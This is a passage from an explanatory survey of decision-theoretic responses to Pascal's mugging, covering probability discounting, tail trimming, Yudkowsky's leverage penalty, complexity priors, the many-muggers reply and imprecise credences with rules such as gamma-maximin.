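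When the agent compares A with C, it treats numbers 1 and 2 as separate states, because C pays $1,000 on one and $1 on the other. Each has a probability of 0.01, so the agent ignores both. On the remaining numbers, C pays $1 and A pays nothing, so the agent prefers C to A. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and whichever of the three it picks, it prefers another. A plain expected-value maximiser avoids this cycle because it values A at 20, C at 10.99 and B at 10.

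The agent could use a single division of the states for all the available options. When the options are A, B and C, it then ignores numbers 1 and 2 and chooses B. If C is removed, numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state that the agent doesn't ignore, so it chooses A. Removing C therefore changes the agent's choice between A and B, even though it wouldn't have chosen C.

Kosonen also considers comparing each option separately with doing nothing. This makes the division of states independent of the other options. However, the agent may again ignore different numbers for different options and repeat the mistake from the 0.03 example.

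Another flaw of comparing options directly, whether in pairs or all at once, is that the agent's choice can depend on whether the prospects share a source of randomness, even though this doesn't change the odds of either one. Suppose the prizes in the 0.03 example depend on a separate coin for each prospect, and each coin occasionally lands on its edge and pays $100. The chances of winning each amount are the same as before, but the agent now prefers A.

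### How finely to divide the possibilities

An agent that ignores improbable outcomes or states can make any possibility improbable by describing it in enough detail. Pruss (2022) imagines a lottery that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some very large N and pays that many dollars. The lottery is clearly worth playing. But if N is 2 billion, each number has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an agent that ignores outcomes with probabilities below 10⁻⁹ has nothing left to evaluate.

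More ordinary choices have the same problem. A commenter under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a blog post by Kaj Sotala, imagines that eating badly adds a one-in-a-million chance of catching each of a million diseases. If the agent considers each disease separately and its threshold is above one in a million, it ignores them all. But if the risks are independent, the chance of catching at least one is about 63%, and an agent that considered this combined risk would change its diet.

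Kosonen suggests counting two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This stops irrelevant details, such as the colour of the mugger's coat, from splitting an outcome in two. The suggestion doesn't help in Pruss's lottery, where every prize is worth a different amount. The agent could lower its threshold until some outcomes meet it, but this may fail for a dart that can land on any point of a board, because each point may have a probability of exactly zero.

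*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, proposes pooling each payoff with its neighbours until the pool's probability passes the threshold. This works well for the dart and for Pruss's lottery. But in the test case, the nearest neighbour of the mugger's 10¹⁸ days is the outcome in which he delivers nothing. Pooling the two would give an average of +99 days, so the agent would pay. The designer therefore also has to choose a limit on how far a pool can reach.

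Tarsney mentions two other amendments. In one, the agent ignores only outcomes that are at least, say, a billion times less probable than the likeliest one. It would then count every prize in Pruss's lottery. But a mugger could get around this rule by adding a consolation prize. Suppose that if he fails to deliver, his victim receives a nearly worthless random prize that comes in 10¹⁷ slightly different sizes. Each size has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, so the promised 10¹⁸ days, which have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, become the likeliest single outcome, and the agent counts them and pays.

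Alternatively, the agent could ignore the least probable outcomes until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Pruss objects that this rule doesn't determine which outcomes to ignore. In his lottery every number is equally probable, so the agent could ignore the lowest prizes first or the highest, and the two choices give the lottery different values.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that which states an agent ignores as improbable inevitably depends on how it divides them up. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so the agent needs a procedure for telling these lotteries from muggings. Any such procedure, Cibinel argues, leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

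### Trimming the tails

The most promising versions ignore extreme outcomes instead of improbable ones. Under tail discounting, the agent orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the threshold from each end. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and calculates expected utility from them. If options tie, it compares their ordinary expected utilities.

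In the test case, with a threshold of 10⁻⁹, trimming the best slice of paying's possible outcomes removes the whole 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger delivers. This leaves only the loss of 1 day, so the agent refuses.

Describing outcomes more finely barely affects this agent. It considers the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, which hardly changes when that outcome is split into a thousand nearly identical ones. In Pruss's lottery with N at 2 billion, the agent trims about two numbers from each end and values the lottery at about $1 billion, as a plain expected-value maximiser does.

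Tail discounting also gives the right answer in the 0.03 example. The agent removes a probability of 0.03 from each end of both prospects, leaving 0.94. In A, trimming the top removes the 0.01 chance of $100 and 0.02 of the chance of $10, leaving a 0.48 chance of $10. In B, it removes the 0.02 chance of $100 and 0.01 of the chance of $10, which also leaves 0.48. Both are worth 0.48/0.94 × 10 ≈ 5.1. Under the tie-breaker, A is worth 6 and B is worth 6.9, so the agent chooses B.

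Kosonen's stochastic discounting gives the same verdict through a different calculation. The agent multiplies the smallest possible gain by the chance of gaining at least that much. It then multiplies each further increase by the chance of reaching the higher level, and adds the products, stopping when the chance falls below the threshold. Both A and B give a 0.51 chance of at least $10, which contributes 5.1. The chance of reaching $100 is below 0.03 in both, so the agent leaves out the increase from $10 to $100. In effect, it treats a prize of $100 as a prize of $10. It handles losses in the same way.

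### What trimming leaves open

A designer who trims the tails must also decide whether the agent considers its total happiness or the change each option makes to it. Suppose the agent thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of well over 10¹⁸ happy days anyway, perhaps because there might be a heaven. If it considers totals, 10¹⁸ days no longer falls in the extreme slice it ignores, so it counts the mugger's promise and pays.

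Looking at changes avoids this, because the agent has only a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of gaining 10¹⁸ days by paying. But it can make the agent ignore losses it would otherwise take seriously. In another of Kosonen's examples, an agent with $2,000 and a threshold of 0.02 can either take $1 for certain or accept a gamble with a 0.99 probability of winning $10 and a 0.01 probability of losing $1,000. If the agent applies stochastic discounting to changes, it ignores the loss, values the gamble at 9.9 and accepts it. If it applies the same rule to totals, it values the gamble at about 2,000 and the certain dollar at 2,001, so it declines the gamble. Kosonen thinks the version based on changes is closer to the purpose of discounting, though she notes that it must sometimes violate dominance.

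Neither version helps when the mugger offers a tiny improvement to a chance that is already large. Suppose the agent will receive 10¹⁸ happy days if a coin lands tails. The coin is very slightly biased towards heads, and in exchange for 1 day the mugger will let the agent win on heads instead. This raises its chance of winning by 10⁻¹⁶, so the switch is worth 100 days in expectation, as in the test case. The agent accepts, because winning and losing are now both about 50% likely and it trims away only a billionth of each. It also accepts if it looks at changes, because switching has about a 50% chance of gaining 10¹⁸ days and about the same chance of losing them.

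Tarsney, whose argument this example follows, thinks most real choices about tiny probabilities have this form. A voter's candidate usually has a fair chance already, and one vote raises it slightly. Spending money to prevent human extinction is similar. If the risk is about 50%, an agent that trims the tails will sacrifice as much for a tiny reduction as a plain maximiser with the same values would.

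Modifying the rule can't fully solve this. An agent that always refused such offers would have to prefer some fixed, guaranteed improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability, however large the prize. Tarsney proves that no agent can do this while satisfying three modest conditions: its preferences are not circular, it prefers the better of two guaranteed outcomes, and for every outcome there is a better one and a worse one.

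A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the agent always prefers one extra day in every state to a shift of one-third in probability. (A realistic shift would be far smaller, but the steps would be the same.) The agent starts with 4 happy days in every state. At each step, it gains 1 day in every state and then loses 4 days in one of them:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
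|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Losing 4 days in one state moves a probability of one-third from a better outcome to a worse one. The agent ignores shifts of that size, so it welcomes every step. It starts with 4 days for certain and ends with 3, so either it prefers 3 days to 4 or its preferences form a cycle. If it ignored only shifts of 10⁻⁹ or less, the cycle would take about a billion steps. Tarsney concedes that very long cycles are less troubling than short ones, but still considers them a serious drawback.

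He describes a rule, quantile discounting, under which an agent refuses every offer of this kind. The agent compares two options percentile by percentile and ignores any advantage confined to a small enough range of percentiles. By his theorem, its preferences must sometimes form a cycle. The theorem also applies to bounded utility. If an agent with bounded utility expects a future close to its maximum utility, a sure improvement adds almost nothing, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future can matter more.

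Discounting also conflicts with the Ex Ante Pareto principle, which was a problem for bounded utility too. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is below the threshold, so under the discounting rule the shot is better for each of them. But the bullet will probably hit somebody, so an agent that considers the whole crowd should judge the shot to be worse. Stochastic and tail discounting also violate the Independence axiom, which leaves agents that use them open to a money pump.

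### Reasons for choosing a particular threshold

Buffon and Condorcet took their thresholds from risks that people ignore. Sotala's post starts instead from the point that the long-run argument for maximising expected utility fails when an agent will face too few similar gambles.

He therefore suggests ignoring a probability p if L × p is less than R. L is the number of deals with probability p that the agent could make in its lifetime, and R is the number of successes it must expect before it takes such deals seriously. If R is 1, an agent that could make a billion such deals would ignore probabilities below 10⁻⁹.

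Sotala works through a world that lasts 1,000 units of time and offers three actions:

| Action | Time taken | Chance of success | Expected utility each time | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 |
| B | 3 | 10⁻¹⁴ | astronomically large | about 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 |

The agent expects B to succeed far less than once, so it counts B as worth nothing. Repeating A for the whole period is worth 2,000 and repeating C is worth 4,000, so the agent chooses C. A plain maximiser would choose B and almost certainly get nothing.

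The weak point is R. Sotala says that 1 is probably too high, because people who used it would not wear seat belts, but he doesn't know how to choose a better value. One commenter objects that lowering R to get the right answer about seat belts solves the mugging only by definition. L is uncertain too, and Sotala asks whether it should cover one individual or a whole species. The choice matters a great deal for software that can run in many copies. If the copies could make 10¹⁷ such deals between them, a threshold based on all those deals would be 10⁻¹⁷, and every copy would pay the mugger.

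Other proposals rely on the limits of the agent's knowledge. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that a credence can combine uncertainty about which model is right with the probabilities each model implies, and that an agent may know those probabilities only to a certain precision. This is a good reason to distrust a figure like 10⁻¹⁶, but a weaker reason to replace it with zero, since the true figure could just as well be higher.

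*Bounding the Long Tail*, an unreviewed preprint by Razdan that reports no experiments, applies a similar idea to AI agents. He proposes that an agent should ignore any hypothesis less probable than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning or perception. Engineers could estimate the probability of such a failure from component failure rates and past errors, and he gives 10⁻¹⁰ or less as a plausible figure for a well-designed system. A filter would discard outcomes below the threshold before the agent chooses. Razdan also recommends that the agent keep a record of deceptive offers and adjust the threshold where they are common.

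He justifies this threshold by arguing that if a hypothesis is less probable than a malfunction, no evidence could make it the more probable of the two, because a malfunction would explain the same evidence. But that depends on how specific the evidence is. In a lottery with 100 billion tickets, a particular ticket has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of winning, which is below his threshold. If the official result then names that ticket, the agent should believe it, because a faulty agent would be no more likely to misread the result as that number than as any other.

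A commenter under Sotala's post had reached the same figure by assuming that at least one of roughly ten billion people must be completely detached from reality, and that nobody can be sure they aren't that person. Another commenter replied that the main reason to disregard this possibility is that an agent so deluded couldn't tell which choices were good, rather than that the possibility is improbable. This reply gives an agent no reason to ignore a mugger whose offer it understands.

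Razdan's threshold also falls as the system becomes more reliable. He suggests that a committee of independent agents could safely consider smaller probabilities than a single agent could. If three agents each have a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of failing, the chance that a majority fail is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. A committee with that threshold would consider the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ probability and pay, while each member acting alone would refuse.

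Razdan answers the worry about rare disasters by saying that most serious risks are far more probable than the threshold, and that specialised safety analyses can use different thresholds for the rest. A more basic problem is that his filter discards outcomes one at a time, as naive discounting does. An agent that used only this filter would therefore see no reason to accept a free lottery ticket, even though Razdan says that his framework preserves dominance.

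## Lowering the probability as the claimed stakes rise

An agent with a leverage penalty keeps an unbounded utility function and counts every probability, however small. It resists the mugger because its credence in his claim falls as the claim gets bigger. If the claim implies that one agent can affect N others, its prior probability is at most k/N, where k is a constant. Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres were similar, but the leverage penalty comes with an argument for how fast the credence should fall.

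### The counting argument

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's 2007 post wanted to treat worlds in which huge numbers of people get hurt as improbable. The economist Robin Hanson, also in the comments, thought it more promising to assume that the fate of so many people rarely depends on what one random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky at first read this as another arbitrary penalty, but he changed his mind when he saw that 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

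In *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013), he named this a leverage penalty and put a number on it. His argument has two premises:

1. At most 10 people can be solely responsible for an event, if that means that the chain of causes behind it runs through no more than 10 people's decisions.
2. At most 10 such events can settle a person's fate, if "fate" means something final enough that about 10 decisions of similar weight fix it.

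Each person's fate therefore has at most 100 deciders. If M people exist, there are at most 100 × M pairs of a decider and a person whose fate he decides. Someone who decides the fates of X people belongs to X of those pairs, so at most 100 × M/X people can do so. A person picked at random has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them. In a world of a billion people, for example, at most 100,000 people, or 1 in 10,000, can each decide the fates of a million.

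One commenter tried to get around the premises with an example involving a very small harm. A being who runs our world as a simulation (a "Matrix Lord", in Yudkowsky's story) says that he runs a long series of such worlds. In each one, he offers a few people the chance to pay $5 to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex worlds. (A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.) A speck of dust doesn't decide anyone's fate, so the limit of 100 deciders doesn't apply, and perhaps one person in a billion could have this much influence.

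But the arithmetic doesn't work. Suppose each world contains 10¹¹ lives, so that 100 people in it get the offer and refuse. After a googolplex worlds, each new one would receive about 100 googolplex specks, far more than the eyes of 10¹¹ people could hold. As long as harms add up and a life can hold only a limited amount of harm, people with that much influence must be rare.

A more doubtful assumption is that the agent should think of itself as a random draw from everyone in the world the mugger describes. Another commenter pointed out that this commits the agent to the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. That argument holds that being born early in history is evidence that history will be short, because only a small share of the people in a long history are born early. The commenter also imagined a mugger who says that all his victims will know they are powerless. The agent doesn't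 know this about itself, so if the mugger is honest, the agent must be the one who decides.

Whether the leverage penalty works depends on how the agent reasons about its place in the world. Suppose the mugger's world has a prior probability of p. If the agent divides p equally among the N people in that world, the probability that it occupies its own position there is p/N, and learning that it isn't a victim doesn't raise this back to p. But some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which first multiplies each world's probability by the number of observers it contains. The two factors of N then cancel, so once the agent sees that it isn't a victim, it is left with p and no penalty. A designer who adopts the penalty therefore has to reject this assumption, which is still disputed.

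### The test case

The leverage penalty changes neither the agent's utilities nor its rule for choosing, so its break-even probability is still 10⁻¹⁸, and the penalty has to lower its credence below that for it to refuse. With a credence of at most k/N, a promise of N happy days is worth at most k days, however large N is. The agent gives up 1 day by paying, so it is sure to refuse only if k is below 1.

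In the test case, the credence of 10⁻¹⁶ equals 100/10¹⁸, so k is 100 and the agent pays. Yudkowsky's upper bound happens to use the same constant, but it covers only the chance that anyone is in a position to do so much good. The mugger must also have the powers he claims and keep his word, so a designer can defend a much lower k.

With k at 0.5, the agent refuses in the test case and keeps refusing as the mugger adds zeros. It also ignores his threat, because 10¹⁸ bad days at a credence of 0.5/10¹⁸ are worth half a day. But the mugger can still succeed by asking for less, since the agent will give up anything under 12 hours for a promise of any size. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in which someone turns down an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for $5, gives a credence of exactly 1 in 3↑↑↑3, and then haggles. The mugger offers to save one five-hundredth as many lives for a penny. The credence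 rises by a factor of 500, so the penny buys one life in expectation, and the victim accepts.

### Adding a penalty for complexity

Yudkowsky concludes that the agent needs a simplicity prior as well. On its own, such a prior protects the agent only up to a certain size of claimed stakes. A hypothesis that takes 60 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁸, and one that takes 332 bits has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A full description of a Matrix Lord would include the laws of his universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. If that takes more than 332 bits, as it easily could, even a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives would not make the offer attractive.

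For this reason, Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days are too few to show the problem he meant to raise. Yudkowsky would already give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of being a Matrix Lord. But to offset a promise of a googolplex lives, the description would have to be more than a googol bits long, and "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100" is very short.

With both penalties, the agent's credence in a hypothesis is at most

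k × 2^(−L) / N

where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The promise is then worth at most k × 2^(−L) days. If the mugger's story takes 60 bits and k is 100, that is about 10⁻¹⁶ of a day, so neither a bigger promise nor any realistic discount will tempt the agent.

Using both penalties also makes the expected utility converge. With the leverage penalty alone, the agent could assign a credence of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the sum, which grows without limit. The credences would also add up to more than 1. With both penalties, each hypothesis adds at most k × 2^(−L). Under the usual convention that no program is the beginning of another, the terms 2^(−L) add up to no more than 1, so the sum is at most k.

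De Blanc's theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that a computer could calculate a positive lower limit for each hypothesis's probability, and the combined prior doesn't meet that assumption. The leverage penalty lowers a hypothesis's probability as its program's output grows, and no computer can work out in advance how large every program's output might be.

Yudkowsky wondered whether the two penalties might contradict each other, because they have separate origins. To show that they don't, he described a multiverse in which each universe has an amount of reality that depends on the length of its program and is divided among everything in it. A commenter objected that a decision theory shouldn't depend on speculative claims about what exists. Yudkowsky answered that he was using the multiverse only to show that the penalties are consistent, not claiming that it exists. That is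 a fair answer, but it gives a designer no reason to think the resulting probabilities are accurate.

### Evidence that can't convince the agent

The title *Pascal's Muggle* refers to the main objection to the penalty. (In the Harry Potter books, a Muggle is a person without magic.) The mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and his victim uses the penalty to put the chance at about 1 in a googolplex. The victim still refuses to pay after the mugger tears open the sky and people on the next street scream. He is willing to believe that the man is a Matrix Lord, but not that paying him will save so many people.

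His reasoning follows from Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he isn't, seeing it multiplies the odds that he is honest by a billion. The table applies this rule to promises of happy days, for an agent with k set to 0.5, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds.

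| Days promised | Credence before the miracle | Credence after | Bits of evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 61 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹² | 333 |
| a googolplex | 0.5 in a googolplex | 500 million in a googolplex | about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

In the first two rows, the agent can still change its mind, because a sequence of 333 coin tosses carries 333 bits and human eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. The last row requires a likelihood ratio of about 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, which is out of reach, since Yudkowsky's generous limit for everything a person could see in a century is 10 to the power of 10²⁶. Long before the evidence seemed that strong, it would be more probable that the agent's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false memory of it. More sensors would hardly help an artificial agent, because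 there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms within range of our telescopes.

The penalty can also distort beliefs unrelated to muggers. In Yudkowsky's sequel, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. Her colleague works out that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves. That would give them so much leverage that, under the penalty, he concludes the equations must be wrong. She suggests that her own actions might have no net effect on that future. He replies that so few people have ever lived that each must have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over it, and dividing a googolplex by ten trillion barely reduces it. Rejecting a well-supported theory for this reason would be a serious fault in an agent that does science.

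### What to do when the sky opens

Yudkowsky first defends the penalty by arguing that it causes no such trouble for stakes the size of the visible universe. He supposes that the 100 billion humans who have ever lived share responsibility for about 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome. If the experiences of early humans really are unique to them, looking around a room provides enough evidence. The penalty therefore lets an agent believe it has enormous influence, provided that its experiences are about as rare as that influence.

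His second defence concerns the agent's choice. In every row of the table, the promise is worth half a day before the miracle and 500 million days after it. The agent therefore pays once the sky opens, even in the last row, where it remains almost certain that paying will achieve nothing. How much it will give up depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. On this defence, the Muggle who still refuses has failed to multiply the small probability by the size of the promise. Yudkowsky thinks paying is less stupid than refusing, but he suspects the argument is too clever. It also doesn't help the physicist, whose problem is what to believe.

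He would prefer an agent that questions its own prior. If the agent gave a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw strong evidence for it, the agent most likely miscalculated that probability. It should then reconsider both the prior and the evidence instead of mechanically applying Bayes's rule.

The mugger can fairly reply that if the agent would believe him after a miracle, and the miracle's likelihood ratio is at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, then its credence now must be at least 1 divided by that number. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even that credence easily justifies paying $5. Yudkowsky admits that refusing at this point is incoherent, but he thinks incoherence is acceptable in an agent with limited computing power, which can't foresee everything that its assumptions imply. Such an agent reviews its prior only after actually seeing the miracle. He concedes that this part of the proposal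 is underspecified. A programmer would still have to decide what evidence triggers the review and what the new prior should be. Yudkowsky later changed his description of the whole problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017) agrees that the agent should refuse before the miracle and pay after it, but calls the leverage penalty a crude hack. He thinks the chance that the man is a Matrix Lord is far higher than 5 in a googolplex. He still refuses because he is choosing a policy, and if people paid anyone who named a big enough number, more strangers would name big numbers. Once the mugger has torn open the sky, he has plainly spent more than $5 on the demonstration, so he has little to gain by lying.

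Mowshowitz's policy of refusing to pay, because paying attracts more swindlers, is sensible against ordinary swindlers, but Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't help a maximiser with unbounded utility. The harm from attracting more swindlers falls in the everyday world, and without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs it. Mowshowitz answered that his policy also affects everyone who reasons as he does, including people in the mugger's other worlds, and that they can't all be in a position to save so many lives, but this answer is very close to Hanson's counting argument.

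### Rewards that aren't people

The counting argument works because the agent could have been one of the people whose fates are at stake. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post therefore had the mugger threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs instead. Pigs don't consider whether to pay muggers, so an agent considering this can tell that it isn't one of the pigs. Another commenter proposed a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as the deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Since there is only one victim, the agent has no large group to compare itself with.

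The test case has the same gap, because the mugger promises the 10¹⁸ happy days to the agent itself and nobody else's fate is involved. Everyone alive could make such a choice about their own life without contradicting either of Yudkowsky's premises.

His 2013 version partly fixes this problem by letting the designer count causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects, instead of people. Few nodes can have a unique influence over N others, whether those are people, pigs or days. In a life of 10¹⁸ days, only a handful can determine how long the life lasts, so a day picked at random has only a tiny chance of being one of them. But the agent must then regard today as a random draw from all its days, which is the doomsday argument on a smaller scale.

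The repair works only if the penalty depends on the same quantities as the utility function. This is easy enough for an agent that values happy days or paperclips, since more of either means more nodes. But if the agent's utility function could give one small object a value of 10¹⁸, the mugger could promise that object, and the penalty would be far too small to matter.

### Penalising long computations

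Yudkowsky's 2007 post considers another way to lower the probability: penalising hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. A program that simulates N people has to run for at least N steps. If the agent divides each hypothesis's prior by its running time, the prior probability of a promise affecting N people falls by at least a factor of N, as it would under the leverage penalty. This penalty also applies when the stakes are pigs or happy days, and it doesn't require the agent to think of itself as a random draw from anything.

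The drawback is that this penalty applies to every large or complicated world, whether or not the agent can affect it. Yudkowsky asks whether the agent should then conclude that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, which would take less computation. Quantum physics would be penalized even more, because the time that known methods need to simulate it exactly on an ordinary computer can double with each added particle. For a universe of 10⁸⁰ atoms, the penalty would be so severe that no experiment could overcome it. The leverage penalty makes the agent impossible to convince only when a claim involves numbers like a googolplex, but a running-time penalty could make it impossible to convince of standard physics. Yudkowsky called the idea a hack that solves the problem, and doubted that it was true.

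### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, doubt that Pascal can justify any particular rate of decrease. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, he says that his credence in a promise of x days is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss. Whenever he would have promised x days, she will arrange for 2ˣ others to promise the same. Pascal had assumed that the chance of the mugger promising x days was 1/2ˣ, and the extra promisers exactly cancel that factor. The terms of his sum no longer shrink towards zero, so the sum has no finite value. Dividing it by 1,000 quadrillion, because the story about the boss is so implausible, makes no difference.

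If Pascal replaces x with 2ˣ in his formula, the sum converges again. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, since Pascal's only reason for the change is to keep his wallet. The counting argument would give Pascal a better reason because it limits the total at stake, and 2ˣ promises of x days add up to x × 2ˣ days. If the promisers are all honest or all lying, Pascal's credence that they are honest should fall in proportion to that total.

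Hiller and Hasan prefer a different solution, modelled on the reply to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. A stranger asks Pascal to imagine that he refuses the mugger and someone else gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. Pascal thinks this is no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger drew attention to one remote possibility and left its opposites unmentioned. When Pascal includes them all, they cancel, and he keeps his wallet without giving up expected utility.

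The reply doesn't allow Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel out. Pascal also steps away from the mugger, because doing so makes the man less likely to knock him out.

But the possibilities must cancel very precisely. Let q be the agent's credence that refusing will bring it 10¹⁸ happy days. Paying is worth 10¹⁸ × (10⁻¹⁶ − q) − 1 days, so the agent refuses only if q is at least 99% of 10⁻¹⁶. If the credences stay the same, each zero added to the promise makes the largest allowable shortfall ten times smaller, so for a promise of 10²⁰ days, q must be at least 99.99% of 10⁻¹⁶.

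The mugger's promise seems to make a reward for paying more likely than a reward for refusing, since nobody has promised the latter. Hiller and Hasan answer that his offer is evidence that he lacks the powers he claims, because someone who had them probably wouldn't ask for a wallet. This is a good reason for the agent to lower its credence that he can deliver anything. But the agent's choice depends on the difference between its credence that paying will be rewarded and its credence that refusing will be, and lowering both doesn't make them equal. Among beings who have such powers and do ask for wallets, those who reward payment may still outnumber those who reward refusal.

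Hiller and Hasan's stranger allows that some possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, and that Pascal should perhaps accept if the two sides don't balance. He claims only that Pascal has no reason to favour either side. That may well be true of a person in an alley, but it doesn't much help an agent that calculates both credences, because such an agent has no reason to find them exactly equal, as Yudkowsky noted of the threat.

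## Using a set of probabilities and a cautious rule

An agent with imprecise credences can leave open whether a reward for paying is more likely than a reward for refusing, which an agent with a single probability function can't do. Its credal set may contain probability functions that rank these two probabilities differently. The designer must choose which functions go into the set and also give the agent a rule for acting when they differ, because the same set can lead the agent to pay under one rule and refuse under another.

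### Lower and upper expectations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Each probability function in the set is a member with a definite credence in every claim, and each member updates by Bayes's rule when the agent learns something. The members' credences in a claim usually differ, ranging from the claim's lower probability to its upper probability. Members can also disagree about an option's expected utility. The
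option's lower expectation is the smallest expected utility that any member assigns it, and its upper expectation is the largest.

Daniel Ellsberg published a well-known example in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose a winning bet yields 90 units of utility.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
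|---|---|---|
| red | 30 | 30 |
| blue | 0 | 60 |
| red or yellow | 30 | 90 |
| blue or yellow | 60 | 60 |

In experiments, many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set fits both, since in each case people choose the bet whose lower expectation is greater.

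### When evidence calls for a set

The main argument for credal sets is that a single probability can be more precise than the evidence supports. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one side, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Suppose an agent has watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and knows nothing about a second coin. If the agent has precise credences, it will probably give heads a credence of 0.5 for both coins, whereas a credal set lets it keep 0.5 for the first and use the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

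Isaac Levi, another philosopher, stressed that such a range may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that an exact number would be arbitrary, rather than from confusion about one's own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes his remark. Peter Walley, a statistician, argued that when information is scarce, no amount of clever reasoning will reveal a most probable hypothesis or a uniquely reasonable action. An agent with precise probabilities can't suspend judgement by staying out of a bet, because if one side has an expected value of −5, the other has +5. An agent with a credal set can find both sides unacceptable.

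Defenders of precise credences reply that the two coins already differ in how far the next toss would move the agent's credence. This difference reflects the weight of the evidence, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the familiar coin. A rival explanation of the choices Ellsberg described is that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of having an advantage. Such suspicion is appropriate towards a mugger, and an agent can act on it by lowering a single credence, without using a set of probabilities.

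The mugger's word is such thin evidence that imprecise credences seem appropriate, but thin evidence doesn't support a narrow range of probabilities. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the view that the set must include every credence function compatible with the evidence. On that view, the set might include functions that give the mugger a one-in-a-million chance of being honest. A designer who sets the upper probability at 10⁻¹⁶ needs a reason for it, because that claim is about as strong as a precise credence of 10⁻¹⁶.

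### Three rules for choosing

Neiva's *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* gives formal versions of the main rules. Here, P is the credal set and EU_p(X) is the expected utility of option X under the probability function p.

- Gamma-maximin picks the option whose lowest EU_p(X), across every p in P, is highest.
- Maximality permits X if, for every rival Y, there is some p in P with EU_p(X) ≥ EU_p(Y).
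- E-admissibility permits X if there is some p in P with EU_p(X) ≥ EU_p(Y) for every rival Y.

E-admissibility permits an option only if a single probability function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value as every rival, whereas maximality lets the function differ from rival to rival. The two rules agree when there are only two options, as in the test case, but can differ when there are three. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a coin, so its credence in heads covers the range from 0 to 1. Option A pays 10 on heads, option B pays 10 on tails, and option C pays 4 for certain. C is better than A if the chance of heads is below 40%, and better than B if it is above 60%. Neither rival beats C under every function, so maximality permits C. But whatever the chance of heads, either A or B has an expected value of at least 5, so C is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids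 it. Gamma-maximin requires C, because its lower expectation is 4 and the other two have lower expectations of 0.

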